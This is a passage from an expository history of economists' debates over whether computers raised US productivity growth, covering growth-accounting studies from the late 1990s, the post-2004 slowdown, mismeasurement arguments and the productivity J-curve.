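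The assumed noise of 2.5 points agrees with some of the data. In the January 2003 version of *Tracking the New Economy*, Kahn and Rich put the standard deviation of quarterly growth at 2.53 points from 1996 on. But it had been 2.99 in 1974–1995, and an observer in 1996 knew only the older number. With noise of 3.0 points, the sceptic needs about 55 quarters, and with 3.61, the average since 1948, about 80. The gap between the trends matters even more, because the wait is inversely proportional to its square. If the faster trend had been 2.1% instead of 2.7%, the wait with 2.5 points of noise would have been about 153 quarters, or 38 years.

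The example is simpler than the real problem. The observers know both possible trends and the date when the change would have happened. They use final figures, whereas real observers in January 1997 had a figure for 1996 that was two points too low. They also treat each quarter as independent of the last. A boom that lasts for years breaks this assumption and makes the evidence weaker than it looks, while errors that reverse in the next quarter make it stronger than it looks.

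### Evidence from pay and consumption

Observers can detect a change in the productivity trend sooner by also using other data that respond to it. Kahn and Rich used real pay per hour and consumption per hour worked. In the standard theory of growth, both rise in the long run at the same rate as output per hour, because competition raises pay as workers produce more, and people who expect higher incomes spend more. Each series has its own noise, so a change that appears in all three is less likely to be due to chance.

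If each of the other two series added as much evidence as productivity does, and the errors in all three were unrelated, the sceptic's 38 quarters would shrink to 13. But the errors are partly shared, because all three series are divided by hours worked. An undercount of hours would overstate growth in all of them.

In Kahn and Rich's model the economy is always in one of two regimes, with fast or slow trend growth. The 2006 version puts the two rates at 2.9% and 1.3%. Each quarter there is a small chance of a switch, and the model estimates the probability that the economy is in the fast regime. It also includes hours worked, to help separate the business cycle from the trend. The three versions report different delays before the model detects the acceleration:

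| Version | Data used | Probability of the fast regime | Delay reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | Revised figures of 2002 | 0.69 with data to the end of 1998, above 0.9 one quarter later | Within two years |
| October 2003 | Revised figures of 2002 | 0.45 with data to mid-1998, 0.63 one quarter later | Within one quarter |
| November 2006 | Figures as published each August | Distinct rise in 1998, close to certainty in 1999 | Within two years |

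The one-quarter delay in Kahn and Rich's version of October 2003 understates how long the model took to detect the acceleration, because it measures only the gap between the model's estimates with and without hindsight. The probability first passes one half in the second quarter of 1998 with hindsight and in the third without it, but growth had accelerated well before either date. Counting from the start of 1996, the model took eleven quarters to pass one half and thirteen to pass 0.9. The 2006 version is the fairest test, because Kahn and Rich reran the model on the figures available at the time. They found that it would have detected the acceleration well before economists agreed on it.

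Productivity figures alone were not enough to show that growth had accelerated. When Kahn and Rich removed pay and consumption data from their model, the probability of an acceleration was still about 0.5 in mid-2002, after more than six years of faster growth. Similarly, in the worked example with noise of 3.0, the sceptic would be almost exactly undecided after 26 quarters.

The extra data also produced more false alarms. In the January 2003 version, the full model put the probability of a return to fast growth at 0.72 in 1977, 0.82 in 1986 and 0.67 in 1992. With hindsight, the same model puts those probabilities at 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. Kahn and Rich answered that the full model also forecast productivity better than the smaller one, but its typical error one quarter ahead was only slightly lower, at 2.97 points against 3.02. Their better defence, in the October version, is that the model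 was estimated using data from the late 1990s, which showed what a return to fast growth looks like. An analyst in 1986 would have thought such a return much less likely.

From mid-2005 the model began to indicate a possible return to slow growth, because pay had risen slowly. Then the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised pay upward, the signal faded, and Kahn and Rich wrote in November 2006 that the trend remained strong. Economists now date the next slowdown from about 2004, so the unrevised pay figures had been the better guide.

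### Hindsight a decade later

*Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) finds that revisions to published figures are, on average, the smaller part of the problem. It uses 408 successive releases of output per hour, from 1968 to 2023, and 32 releases of total factor productivity. Its model separates the trend from the cycle and lets each new release correct the previous ones. The paper then measures how much of the initial uncertainty about a given year's trend remains as more data come in.

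After every release for that year, including the later revisions, 67% of the uncertainty about the trend in output per hour remains, and 78% for TFP. After twelve more years of growth figures, the shares fall to 26% and 36%. These are shares of variance, so the likely error for output per hour is still about half what it was at the start. Economists learn more about the trend in a given year from growth in later years than from better measurement of the year itself.

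This fits with Edge and colleagues' finding that revisions drove opinion in the late 1990s, when they were unusually large. Revisions are also slow. For output per hour, Goto and colleagues' model gives nearly half of its weight to benchmark revisions, in which statisticians change methods or definitions. These revisions are irregular and can be several years apart. At turning points, such as the one around 2001, the model's estimates from the data then available lag behind its estimates with hindsight.

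Opinions about the 1990s boom went on changing for another two decades. The CBO first estimated underlying TFP growth in 1999 at 1.3% a year, but after revisions in 2021 its estimate was 2.6 to 2.7%. Such estimates can change without new data about the year in question. The CBO's estimate for 2010 fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, then rose to 3.0% in March 2021, while the official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 stayed close to 3.0%. The estimate rose because the CBO had changed its view of how far the economy had been from its potential in 2010.

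## 1999 to 2002: how much of the acceleration was due to computers

By early 2000 the official figures showed a clear acceleration in productivity growth, and economists turned to its cause. Oliner and Sichel had calculated in 1994 that computers were too small a part of the economy to add much to growth. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they ran nearly the same calculation on newer data and concluded that computers accounted for most of the acceleration. They argued that the facts had changed after 1995, and did not retract their view of the earlier years.

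### The 1994 calculation, run again

Both papers use the same growth-accounting formula. The table compares their inputs and results.

| | 1994 paper, 1970–92 | 2000 paper, 1974–90 | 2000 paper, 1991–95 | 2000 paper, 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of computer hardware, per year | 27.6% | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Hardware's share of income | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Hardware's contribution to output growth, points a year | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
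| Software's contribution | – | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Communication equipment's contribution | – | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| All three | – | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.08 |

Faster growth in hardware did the most to raise its contribution. If hardware's share of income had stayed at 1.4%, faster growth alone would have raised the contribution from 0.24 points to about 0.50. The growth rate had doubled, which Oliner and Sichel had told readers in 1994 to look for as the sign of a surge. Hardware alone was already contributing more than the 0.56 points that their fast-growth projection gave for hardware, software and computer staff combined in 2003.

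Some of the gap between the two papers comes from new definitions. Oliner and Sichel added communication equipment, because firms now used computers mainly in networks. They also counted software that firms wrote themselves or commissioned, where before they had counted only packaged programs.

The third change was in how they measured the stock of computers. In 1994 they used its market value, and in 2000 they used how much work the machines could do. Their example is a firm with a new Pentium and two three-year-old 486 computers, each half as powerful as the Pentium, assuming every machine lasts four years. The two old machines together do as much work as the Pentium, so the firm has two Pentiums' worth of computing. But the old machines have only one year left, so together they would sell for about a quarter of the Pentium's price, and the market value of all three is about one and a quarter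 Pentiums.

Oliner and Sichel wrote that this change would have made their earlier estimates "somewhat larger" but would not have altered the conclusion. The 1994 figures imply that hardware contributed about 0.17 points a year in 1974–90, compared with 0.28 in the new paper, though the years match only roughly. New definitions and revised data added about a tenth of a point to the estimate. They cannot explain the jump after 1995, because the new paper uses the same definitions for both halves of the 1990s.

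The income share still depended on an assumed return. The return assumed for a personal computer in 1997 was 68 cents on the dollar, of which 34 cents covered the fall in the machine's price. The average for all computers in the 1994 paper was 37 cents. This method assigns a higher return when prices fall faster. Their statement that computers were earning more than in the early 1990s therefore follows from the assumption that firms invest sensibly. If firms had bought too many computers, as Morrison estimated they did in the 1980s, the true contribution was smaller.

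### Making computers and using them

Firms that buy better computers raise labour productivity through capital deepening, while computer makers that become more efficient raise total factor productivity (TFP).

Economists had little direct data on how efficiently chip makers worked, so Oliner and Sichel inferred it from prices. If chip prices fall 40% in a year while wages and other input costs stay the same, chip makers must produce about two-thirds more from each unit of input to cover their costs. By this method, they estimated that TFP grew by 45% a year in semiconductors and 16% in computer making in 1996–99. The two industries' sales equaled only about 2% of business output, but they contributed 0.63 of the 1.25 percentage points of annual TFP growth.

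Oliner and Sichel then divided up the rise in labour productivity growth, from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% in 1996–99:

| Source | Points of the 1.05-point rise |
|---|---|
| Using: more computers, software and communication equipment per hour worked | 0.46 |
| Making: TFP growth in computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| TFP growth in other chips | 0.11 |
| TFP growth in the rest of nonfarm business | 0.32 |
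| Other capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Labour quality | −0.13 |

The first two lines come to 0.72 points, or about two-thirds of the rise. The 0.32 points in the rest of business are harder to interpret. Firms may have found better ways to use their computers, or they may just have been busy. Oliner and Sichel checked whether online trade could explain these gains. They took a generous estimate of $135 billion in online sales in 1999 and assumed that selling online saved 10% of the cost. That gave a saving of $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output. Spread over four years, it adds well under 0.1 points a year.

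In a similar calculation in 2000, Dale Jorgenson of Harvard and Kevin Stiroh also found that computers' contribution to growth had risen, but their estimates were smaller. They estimated that computer hardware added 0.17 percentage points a year to output growth in 1974–95 and 0.36 in 1996–98, compared with Oliner and Sichel's 0.58 for the later period. Most of the difference comes from two choices. Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the services of owner-occupied houses and household durables as output, which made business computers a smaller part of the economy they measured. They also assumed that new equipment takes a year to become productive, which lowered their estimate because firms were buying more each year.

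Other assumptions could change the estimate much more. Karl Whelan of the Federal Reserve Board assumed that old computers stay fully useful until firms scrap them, and put hardware's contribution at 0.82 points. His colleague Michael Kiley assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's work, and estimated a contribution of −0.27 points a year from 1985 to 1998. In his model the gains appear only when the investment boom ends. Oliner and Sichel objected that this treats support, training and upkeep as transition costs, although mature computer systems also need a great deal of them. But neither they nor Kiley had a measurement of the disruption.

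Jorgenson and Stiroh, now with Mun Ho, repeated their calculation in 2008 for the private economy, with revised data:

| Points a year | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.49 | 2.70 | 1.21 |
| Using information technology (capital deepening) | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| Making information technology (TFP) | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
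| Labour quality | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| TFP growth elsewhere | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

On these figures, information technology accounts for 0.94 points, nearly four-fifths of the acceleration, and using it contributed almost twice as much as making it. The estimate of TFP growth elsewhere is close to Oliner and Sichel's. But all these economists relied on much the same official prices and the same assumption about returns, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

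### Gordon's dissent

Gordon argued in 1999 that the whole acceleration in trend productivity had come from making computers. After removing the growth he attributed to the business cycle and to changes in how statisticians measured prices, he found a rise of about 0.3 percentage points. He estimated that computer manufacturers had contributed the same amount, which left none of the rise to attribute to firms that used computers. After the national accounts were revised later that year, Gordon's recalculation put the rise in the trend at 0.5 points. Oliner and Sichel pointed out that this was 0.2 points more than computer makers had added.

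Gordon then made a stronger version of the case. In *Was the Economy of the 1990s a New One?* (2000), a briefing for the Senate Budget Committee, he repeated the calculation for smaller and smaller parts of the economy. Durable manufacturing makes long-lasting goods such as machinery, cars and computers.

| Points a year, end of 1995 to end of 1999 | Nonfarm private business | Without computer makers | Without durable manufacturing |
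|---|---|---|---|
| Actual growth in output per hour | 2.82 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Cyclical effect | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Trend growth | 2.28 | 1.87 | 1.43 |
| Trend growth, 1972–95 | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Rise in the trend | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Due to price measurement and labour quality | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Rise left to explain | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Due to more capital per hour | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
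| Due to TFP in making computers and their chips | 0.29 | 0.19 | – |
| Change in other TFP growth | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.28 |

Gordon estimated the cyclical effect from how productivity had moved with the business cycle since the 1950s. By his estimate, it added 0.54 percentage points a year to productivity growth for four years, which would have left output per hour about 2.2% above trend at the end of 1999. He expected that excess to disappear when the boom ended.

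The last column shows the remaining 0.05 points a year. Firms outside durable manufacturing had bought huge numbers of computers, and by the usual formula the extra equipment should have raised their growth by 0.33 points. Gordon thought that either TFP growth in these industries had fallen or the computers had earned almost no return. Most computers were in these industries, so he concluded that Solow's paradox "survives intact for most of the economy".

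The 0.05 is what remains after several subtractions, so an error in any of them would change it a great deal. If the cyclical effect were 0.40 instead of 0.62, the remainder would be 0.27, which would restore most of the missing payoff. Kahn and Rich's criticism that the size of the cyclical effect depends on the assumed trend applies here too. Oliner and Sichel made no cyclical adjustment because they thought it hard to separate the cycle from the trend in the middle of an expansion, but after four years of falling unemployment some adjustment was surely warranted.

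Gordon also argued from history that computers amounted to little compared with electricity, which Paul David had cited as a reason for patience about computers. In Gordon's account, the fast growth from about 1915 to 1972 came from the inventions of 1860 to 1900, including electricity and the internal combustion engine, which spread along with advances in chemicals, petroleum, communication, entertainment and public health. He argued that growth slowed after 1972 because firms had used up most of what these inventions offered. He thought economists, who had spent decades asking why growth was so slow after 1972, should have asked why it had been so fast before.

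Gordon's evidence that computers belonged in a lower class was how buyers responded to falling prices. As machines get cheaper, people put them to less and less valuable uses. The official price of computing power fell by 19.4% a year from 1961 to 2000. If the internet had created valuable new uses, firms should have bought much more computing power for a given fall in price than before. *Technology and Economic Performance in the American Economy* (Gordon, 2002) found that the response had shrunk instead. A 10% fall in price came with roughly 20% more computing power bought from 1972 to 1987, 12% more from 1987 to 1995, and 11% more from 1995 to 1999. Gordon inferred that people had found the most important uses of computers more than a decade earlier.

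Gordon's inference covers only hardware because he distrusted the official prices of software and communication equipment. Spending on hardware did stagnate, at about 1.3% of business output. But *What's New About the New Economy?* (Bosworth and Triplett 2000) reports that information equipment and software together rose from 9% of business investment in 1990 to 22% in 1999, and that software accounted for nearly all of the increase. Firms probably wouldn't have spent so much more on software if they had run out of good uses for computers.

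### The industries that used the computers

Barry Bosworth and Jack Triplett of the Brookings Institution thought that Gordon and his opponents often looked for the gains from computers in the wrong figure, total factor productivity (TFP). If a firm pays the full price for its computers and statisticians measure them properly, the extra output counts as a return on capital and TFP does not change.

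They explained this with a machine-tool factory, built in the nineteenth century, that one of them had visited. Materials came in on the ground floor and workers assembled the finished machines on the third, and as the machines got bigger it became very hard to bring them down. Someone suggested sending the materials up to the third floor and doing the final assembly on the ground floor, and output per hour rose at once. The factory gains the same output whoever makes the suggestion, but the improvement would count as the result of a purchased input if a consultant had charged its full value, and as TFP growth if an employee had made the suggestion without being paid for it.

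By this reasoning, computers could have been useful even if the businesses using them showed no TFP growth. Output per hour is the better test, and Gordon had found almost no acceleration in it outside durable manufacturing.

The industry data available in 2000 could not show how much of the acceleration was due to computers. Bosworth and Triplett reported that industries with more information technology had higher labour productivity, but they found no clear relation between information technology and changes in TFP growth. Some of the heaviest users had the slowest, even negative, TFP growth. The five industries that bought the most computers were financial services, business services, wholesale trade, communications and insurance. These are mostly the hard-to-measure services that Griliches had pointed to. Most of the research also predated the 1999 revision of the national accounts, so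 it left out software.

Revised industry figures supported the view that using computers raised productivity. In 2002 Stiroh compared labour productivity growth across American industries before and after 1995 and found that it had risen significantly more in the industries that used information technology most intensively. Industries that either made the technology or used it heavily accounted for virtually all of the national acceleration. Using newer data, Triplett and Bosworth found that labour productivity and TFP both grew faster in much of the service sector after 1995. This contradicts Gordon's claim that there was little revival outside durable manufacturing.

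In 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, attributed nearly all of the net acceleration to six of the 59 sectors it studied: retail trade, wholesale trade, securities, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. Gains and losses in the other 53 roughly cancelled out, although many of those sectors had also bought a lot of computers. In retailing, McKinsey gave much of the credit to Wal-Mart, whose large stores and efficient supply chain forced competitors to improve. Computers helped to run that supply chain, but management and competition also contributed to the gains.

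Three of the six sectors in McKinsey's result are retailing, wholesaling and securities, so the gains were not confined to factories. But if buying computers were enough to speed up productivity growth, far more than six sectors should have sped up. Stiroh's comparison has a related problem, because an industry that uses many computers may speed up for another reason. Brokers, for example, had plenty of computers and also the biggest stock-market boom in decades.

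International comparisons also suggest caution in crediting computers with fast productivity growth. Paul Schreyer of the OECD found that information technology added to labour productivity growth in all seven large industrial economies from 1990 to 1996. According to Bosworth and Triplett, its contribution was smallest in Japan and Germany, which had some of the fastest productivity growth of the seven.

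### How far Solow and Gordon moved

In March 2000 Louis Uchitelle of the *New York Times* reported that Solow now thought computers were visible in the productivity statistics. Three months later Gordon told the Senate Budget Committee that the paradox was obsolete and that Solow, its inventor, had admitted this, but he then argued that the paradox persisted in most of the economy.

Solow's concession was consistent with his 1987 complaint that productivity growth had not accelerated, because by then it had. The *Times* report is weaker evidence than the calculations of 2000 on whether computers caused the acceleration.

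Gordon moved further, and the change can be followed in his numbers. The 2002 version uses one more year of data and covers the whole of nonfarm private business:

| Points a year | June 2000 | February 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclical effect | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rise in the trend | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Rise left to explain after price measurement and labour quality | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Due to more capital per hour | 0.33 | 0.37 |
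| Due to TFP in making computers and their chips | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Change in other TFP growth | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The 0.37 points for capital in 2002 combine a gain of 0.60 from computers with a loss of 0.23 from other equipment. Gordon now called the revival "impressive and real". He accepted that most of it did not depend on the business cycle and that firms using computers had shared in it. In June 2000 he had thought computers outside durable manufacturing might be earning almost nothing, but he now thought they earned the same return as any other equipment.

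Gordon did not accept that computers had transformed the rest of the economy. Of the 0.22 points of extra TFP growth outside computer making, he traced 0.15 to other durable manufacturing and 0.07 to everything else. Jorgenson and Stiroh were similarly skeptical. They had likened the idea that computers spread invisible benefits through every industry to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released in burning. Oliner and Sichel had not claimed such benefits either. Much of Gordon's dispute with them had been over the size of the cyclical effect, so the gap narrowed when he reduced his estimate of it.

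### The prices behind the result

All of these calculations depend on the official price indexes for computers and semiconductors, which fell very fast in the late 1990s. In Gordon's figures, computer prices fell by 14.7% a year in 1987–95 and 31.2% a year in 1996–99. Economists read the faster decline as faster technical progress. Jorgenson's *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* traced it to the semiconductor industry, where tougher competition had cut the time between generations of chips from three years to two.

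Ilkka Tuomi argued in *Economic productivity in the Knowledge Society* that much of the computers' measured contribution came from the price indexes. If statisticians decide that computing power became cheaper at a faster rate, three numbers in the calculation rise together: the growth of the computer stock, the size of that stock, and the return that computers must earn to make up for their falling prices. Between 1990 and 2000, the stock of computers in American firms roughly doubled when valued at what the firms had paid, but grew 10.7-fold after adjustment for quality.

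Tuomi also doubted that falling chip prices measure efficiency. Intel introduced its Pentium chips at about $1,000 in early 1994, and by the end of that year one cost about $53 to make. With such a margin, the price can fall a long way when rivals catch up, even if manufacturing becomes no more efficient. He also noted that statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality much more thoroughly than most other prices, so measured growth tends to appear in the computer industry.

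His objection is much stronger against the division of credit between industries than against the acceleration itself. Tuomi cites an estimate by Steven Landefeld and Bruce Grimm that quality adjustment of computer prices added at most a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth in real output, which was 4.14% in 1995–99. By Baily and Gordon's earlier test, an error in the price index can explain the acceleration only to the extent that the error grew after 1995. Oliner and Sichel had checked whether weak demand, for example after the Asian crisis, had pushed chip prices down. If it had, Intel's profit margin should have shrunk, but it averaged 25% in 1996–99, up from 20% in 1990–95. As they admitted, this is evidence from only one firm, and Intel was dominant. Valuing computers at what firms paid for them is no better than adjusting for quality, because it treats a 1990 machine and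 a 2000 machine of the same price as equally useful.

Other errors in the indexes lowered the estimated contribution of information technology. Statisticians based the price of software that firms commissioned or wrote themselves largely on programmers' wages, which meant assuming that programmers hardly ever become more productive. Jorgenson called software prices a "statistical blind spot", and by then firms were spending more on software than on hardware. The accounts also missed much of the improvement in communication equipment.

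### What was left to argue about

By 2002 few economists who studied the question denied that manufacturers had become far more efficient at making computers and chips, or that firms' purchases of them had added more to growth after 1995 than before. They still disagreed about the rest of TFP growth. Bosworth and Triplett compared four studies, in which the share of the TFP acceleration that came from making information technology ranged from about a quarter (the president's Council of Economic Advisers) to all of it (Gordon).

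Nobody knew how much unrecorded investment firms had made in reorganisation and training. The stock market valued non-financial companies at 1.2 times the replacement cost of their physical capital in 1995 and 2.4 times in 1999. The rise could have reflected either the large hidden investments that Brynjolfsson and Hitt believed in or a speculative bubble.

The most practical question was whether the faster growth would last. Oliner and Sichel expected a sizable part of the gains from information technology to persist for several years. Gordon pointed out that the gains depended on computer prices falling unusually fast, which was why firms had bought so many computers. Computer prices fell by 12% in the year to the end of 2000, about the same rate as before 1995.

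## 2003 to 2019: growth slows and the dispute reopens

Gordon's doubts looked weak for a few years. American productivity kept growing fast after computer prices stopped falling so steeply, and it held up well through the 2001 recession. In 2008 Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected that output per hour in the private economy would grow by 2.4% a year over the next decade. They thought a return to the slow growth of 1973–95, which averaged 1.49% a year on their figures, was unlikely. On current official figures, output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The two series cover slightly different businesses, but that is unlikely to explain the 0.9-point gap. After ten years, output per hour would be about 9% higher at the projected rate than at the actual one.

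Poor data partly explain why forecasters underestimated the slowdown. Fernald (2014) reported in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* that almost every revision since 2005 had lowered the path of output per hour, mostly because statisticians cut their estimates of output. In the late 1990s, revisions had on balance raised it. Until 2010, the official figures showed productivity rising steadily through the recession of 2008–09. Forecasters in 2008 therefore saw a smaller slowdown than had occurred.

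By 2015 it was hard to dispute that measured productivity growth had slowed. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, put annual growth in output per hour at 2.8% for 1995–2004 and 1.3% from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. He calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Accumulating that much evidence took 43 quarters.

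### A slowdown that began before the crisis

John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco argued in *Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession* (2012) that productivity growth slowed in the early to mid-2000s, before the recession began and before the 2008 financial crisis, which many people blamed for the slowdown. In his account, firms in the recession kept workers and machines they had little use for, much as they had in earlier deep recessions. Once firms were busy again, productivity growth returned to the weak rate of the mid-2000s.

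If the crisis had caused the slowdown, fast growth might have returned as the effects of the crisis wore off. Another possible cause was the housing and lending boom that came before it, so Fernald ranked industries by how much they spent on financial services and compared states with different house-price histories. Neither comparison linked the slowdown to the boom. He found the slowdown in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. He interpreted the years from 1995 to the early 2000s as a temporary surge, after which growth returned to roughly its 1973–95 pace.

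A one-off reorganisation can produce such a surge. Suppose a retailer uses computers to track its stock and over nine years cuts the labour it needs per sale by a fifth. Its output per hour rises by 25%, or 2.5% a year. It keeps that gain, but its productivity then stops growing unless it finds something else to improve. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, suggested that by the mid-2000s firms throughout the supply chain had made the easiest savings of this kind.

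Fernald's work changed some minds. Bradford DeLong, who had studied equipment investment with Summers, had interpreted the same calculations differently in July 2014. By September, he wrote in *Potential Output and Total Factor Productivity since 2000* (DeLong 2014) that he was coming "slowly, hesitantly, and unwillingly" to the view that he had to revise his beliefs about technological change.

Others thought Fernald had dismissed demand too quickly. One reader, in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, pointed out that the only one of the past four decades with sustained strong demand was also the one with rapid growth in what the economy could produce. The reader thought demand deserved 30 to 50% of the credit, while Byrne and his co-authors seemed to give it a tenth at most. It is hard to separate the two causes using a single decade, as Gordon had found in 2000 when he tried to subtract the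 business cycle from the boom.

Fernald's reading also leaves open whether growth will pick up again. Syverson noted that the gains from electrification and the internal combustion engine had come in several waves, so a second wave from computers was possible. Nobody in this exchange predicted when one might come.

### Three trillion dollars of missing output

In the 2010s several economists, including Martin Feldstein of Harvard, revived the argument that official statistics were missing growth. They pointed to smartphones, social networks and online search, which people use for hours a day but spend very little money on. Syverson calculated that if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004, American output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion (15%) higher, or $8,400 per person. Statisticians would have to be missing that much output for the argument to explain the slowdown.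 The version he published in 2017 raised the figure to $3 trillion or more. Byrne and colleagues also arrived at $3 trillion, or 24% of business output, using the business sector alone and a larger slowdown.

Byrne and colleagues applied Baily and Gordon's test, that a measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error has grown. They used outside research to rebuild the price indexes for information technology back to the 1940s. The table gives annual price changes, with their more cautious correction in the last row.

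| | Official, 1995–2004 | Corrected, 1995–2004 | Official, 2004–14 | Corrected, 2004–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | −19.3% | −27.3% | −6.6% | −18.6% |
| Communication equipment | −5.4% | −11.2% | −2.7% | −10.3% |
| All information technology investment | −6.1% | −9.2% | −1.4% | −4.4% |

The official price index for computers did become less accurate, going from falling 8 percentage points a year too slowly to falling 12 points too slowly. After 2010 it fell no faster than the average price of a personal computer, which would mean that machines of a given price had stopped improving. But by then imports made up 90% of the American computer market, up from about half in the mid-1990s, and errors in the price of imported investment goods cancel out of GDP. If firms buy $100 million of foreign computers that are 20% better than statisticians notice, true investment and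 true imports are both $120 million, and GDP subtracts imports. The larger error therefore understated American output by less than the smaller one had, and correcting the prices made the slowdown in output per hour slightly worse.

Smaller corrections went the other way, narrowing the slowdown by about 0.2 points out of a total of more than 1¾. Growing imports had made growth look about 0.1 points a year too fast in 1995–2004, while online shopping, better internet connections and fracking had made it look a little too slow after that.

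The slowdown also occurred in industries where measurement is fairly good. Wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing and utilities all slowed, as did about two-thirds of all industries. Poorly measured industries' share of the business sector rose by about ten percentage points from 1987 to 2013, but holding industry shares at their 1987 values barely changes the size of the slowdown.

Byrne and colleagues argued that business productivity correctly leaves out the enjoyment people get from free online services. They treated an evening on Facebook like an evening spent watching television or playing football with one's children. It may make people happier, but the market economy does not produce the enjoyment. They conceded that if technology now improves leisure more than work, market productivity has become a worse guide to how well off people are.

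Syverson estimated the value of the leisure anyway. Four studies of what households pay, and would be willing to pay, for broadband imply a benefit of $17 billion to $132 billion in 2015. His largest estimate, $842 billion, uses a method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, who valued the time people spend online. Syverson applied their top figure of 3% of income to the roughly 220 million people who had gained broadband since 2004. He included leisure in income, assuming that everyone has 10.8 hours of it a day, worth the average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour. Even with these generous assumptions, the benefit is less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion.

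He then calculated how much the industries that supposedly produced the missing output would have had to grow. According to official figures, real output in computers, telecommunications, media, software and related services grew by about 64% from 2004 to 2015. To account for the missing trillions, it would have had to grow to nearly five times its 2004 level.

Some economists had noticed that national income had exceeded national output since 2004, though the two should be equal. This might have meant that firms were paying workers to make things the firms gave away. But the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

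Syverson's evidence from other countries is weaker than it sounds. Output per hour slowed in 29 of 30 advanced economies, all but Spain, and he found no relation between the size of a country's slowdown and either its use of broadband or the share of its economy that produced information technology. But the comparison with production shares covers about 25 countries, so its estimate is imprecise. Leaving out Ireland, an outlier, plausible estimates run as high as about 0.27 points of slowdown for each percentage point of an economy in those industries. Since their average share was about 6%, the highest of these estimates would be enough to explain the whole average slowdown of 1.2 points.

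Syverson did not think any one of his four tests settled the question. The combined evidence against the claim that free services hid the missing growth is strong, but it is weakest on software. By 2014 about 68% of investment in information technology went to software and specialised equipment. Byrne and colleagues had little research on prices in these categories and had to guess, and they wrote that this had markedly reduced their confidence in the price indexes.

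### Factories that used computers

The new slowdown also led economists to re-examine the years when computers had seemed to raise productivity. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) used data on 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 to compare changes in output per worker between heavier and lighter users of computers, measured by the share of each industry's capital spending that went on them.

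With all industries included, an industry one standard deviation above the average in computer spending gained about 10% more output per worker in each decade. When Acemoglu and colleagues removed the 28 industries that made computers and related electronics, the extra gain peaked at a few percent in the late 1990s and was gone by 2009.

"Return of the Solow Paradox?" tested whether other measures of technology use would restore the result. Measuring computer spending in more recent years did not, and the oldest measure, from 1977 and 1982, best predicted productivity growth in the 1990s. A survey of factories' use of 17 advanced technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools, gave stronger results. In the sectors it covered, productivity grew faster among heavy users of these technologies through the 1980s and 1990s, but their advantage stopped growing after 1999.

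If computers had made an industry more efficient, its costs and prices should have fallen and it should have sold more. Yet in the 1990s the sales of manufacturing industries that used computers heavily began to decline relative to those of other manufacturers, and the decline accelerated in the 2000s. Output per worker rose in the 1990s only because employment fell even faster. Sales in current dollars, which aren't adjusted for quality, fell too, so price indexes that missed improvements in quality can't be the only reason real sales fell.

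A decline in sales does not prove that the computers were useless. Foreign competition might have hit the same industries that automated, and the comparison would miss any benefit that all industries shared equally. The data also cover only manufacturing, while Stiroh, Triplett and Bosworth had found gains in services. Still, the result weakens the confident view of 2002, when even Gordon accepted that computers earned a normal return wherever firms used them.

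According to the Cato Institute's *Understanding Growth Slowdown*, industries that produce information technology account for only 2.5% of the economy's output but most TFP growth since the slowdown of the 1970s. When companies moved much of that production abroad after 2000, the country lost some of its fastest productivity growth.

### The productivity J-curve

Syverson (2018), in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, gave four possible explanations for slow productivity growth despite impressive technology. Hopes for the technology may be false, statisticians may miss the gains, a few firms may capture the gains while others waste effort fighting over them, or the gains may take time to appear. Brynjolfsson's 1993 list was nearly the same, but included mismanagement instead of false hopes.

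That year Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock gave the last explanation a formal model, called the productivity J-curve after the shape that measured productivity traces on a chart. Statisticians count the hours that firms put into complementary investment, such as redesigning work, but not the asset it creates, so measured productivity at first drops or grows more slowly than actual productivity. Later the asset helps produce goods that statisticians do count, and measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity.

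Suppose a firm has the same staff and machines every year and can produce $100 million of goods a year. For four years, its staff spend 5% of their time redesigning the business around new software, and each year's work creates an asset worth $5 million. Each dollar of that asset adds 20 cents to annual output from the following year on, and the asset doesn't wear out.

| Year | Hidden investment ($ million) | Sales ($ million) | Measured TFP growth | Sales plus hidden investment ($ million) |
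|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | −5.0% | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 96 | +1.1% | 101 |
| 3 | 5 | 97 | +1.0% | 102 |
| 4 | 5 | 98 | +1.0% | 103 |
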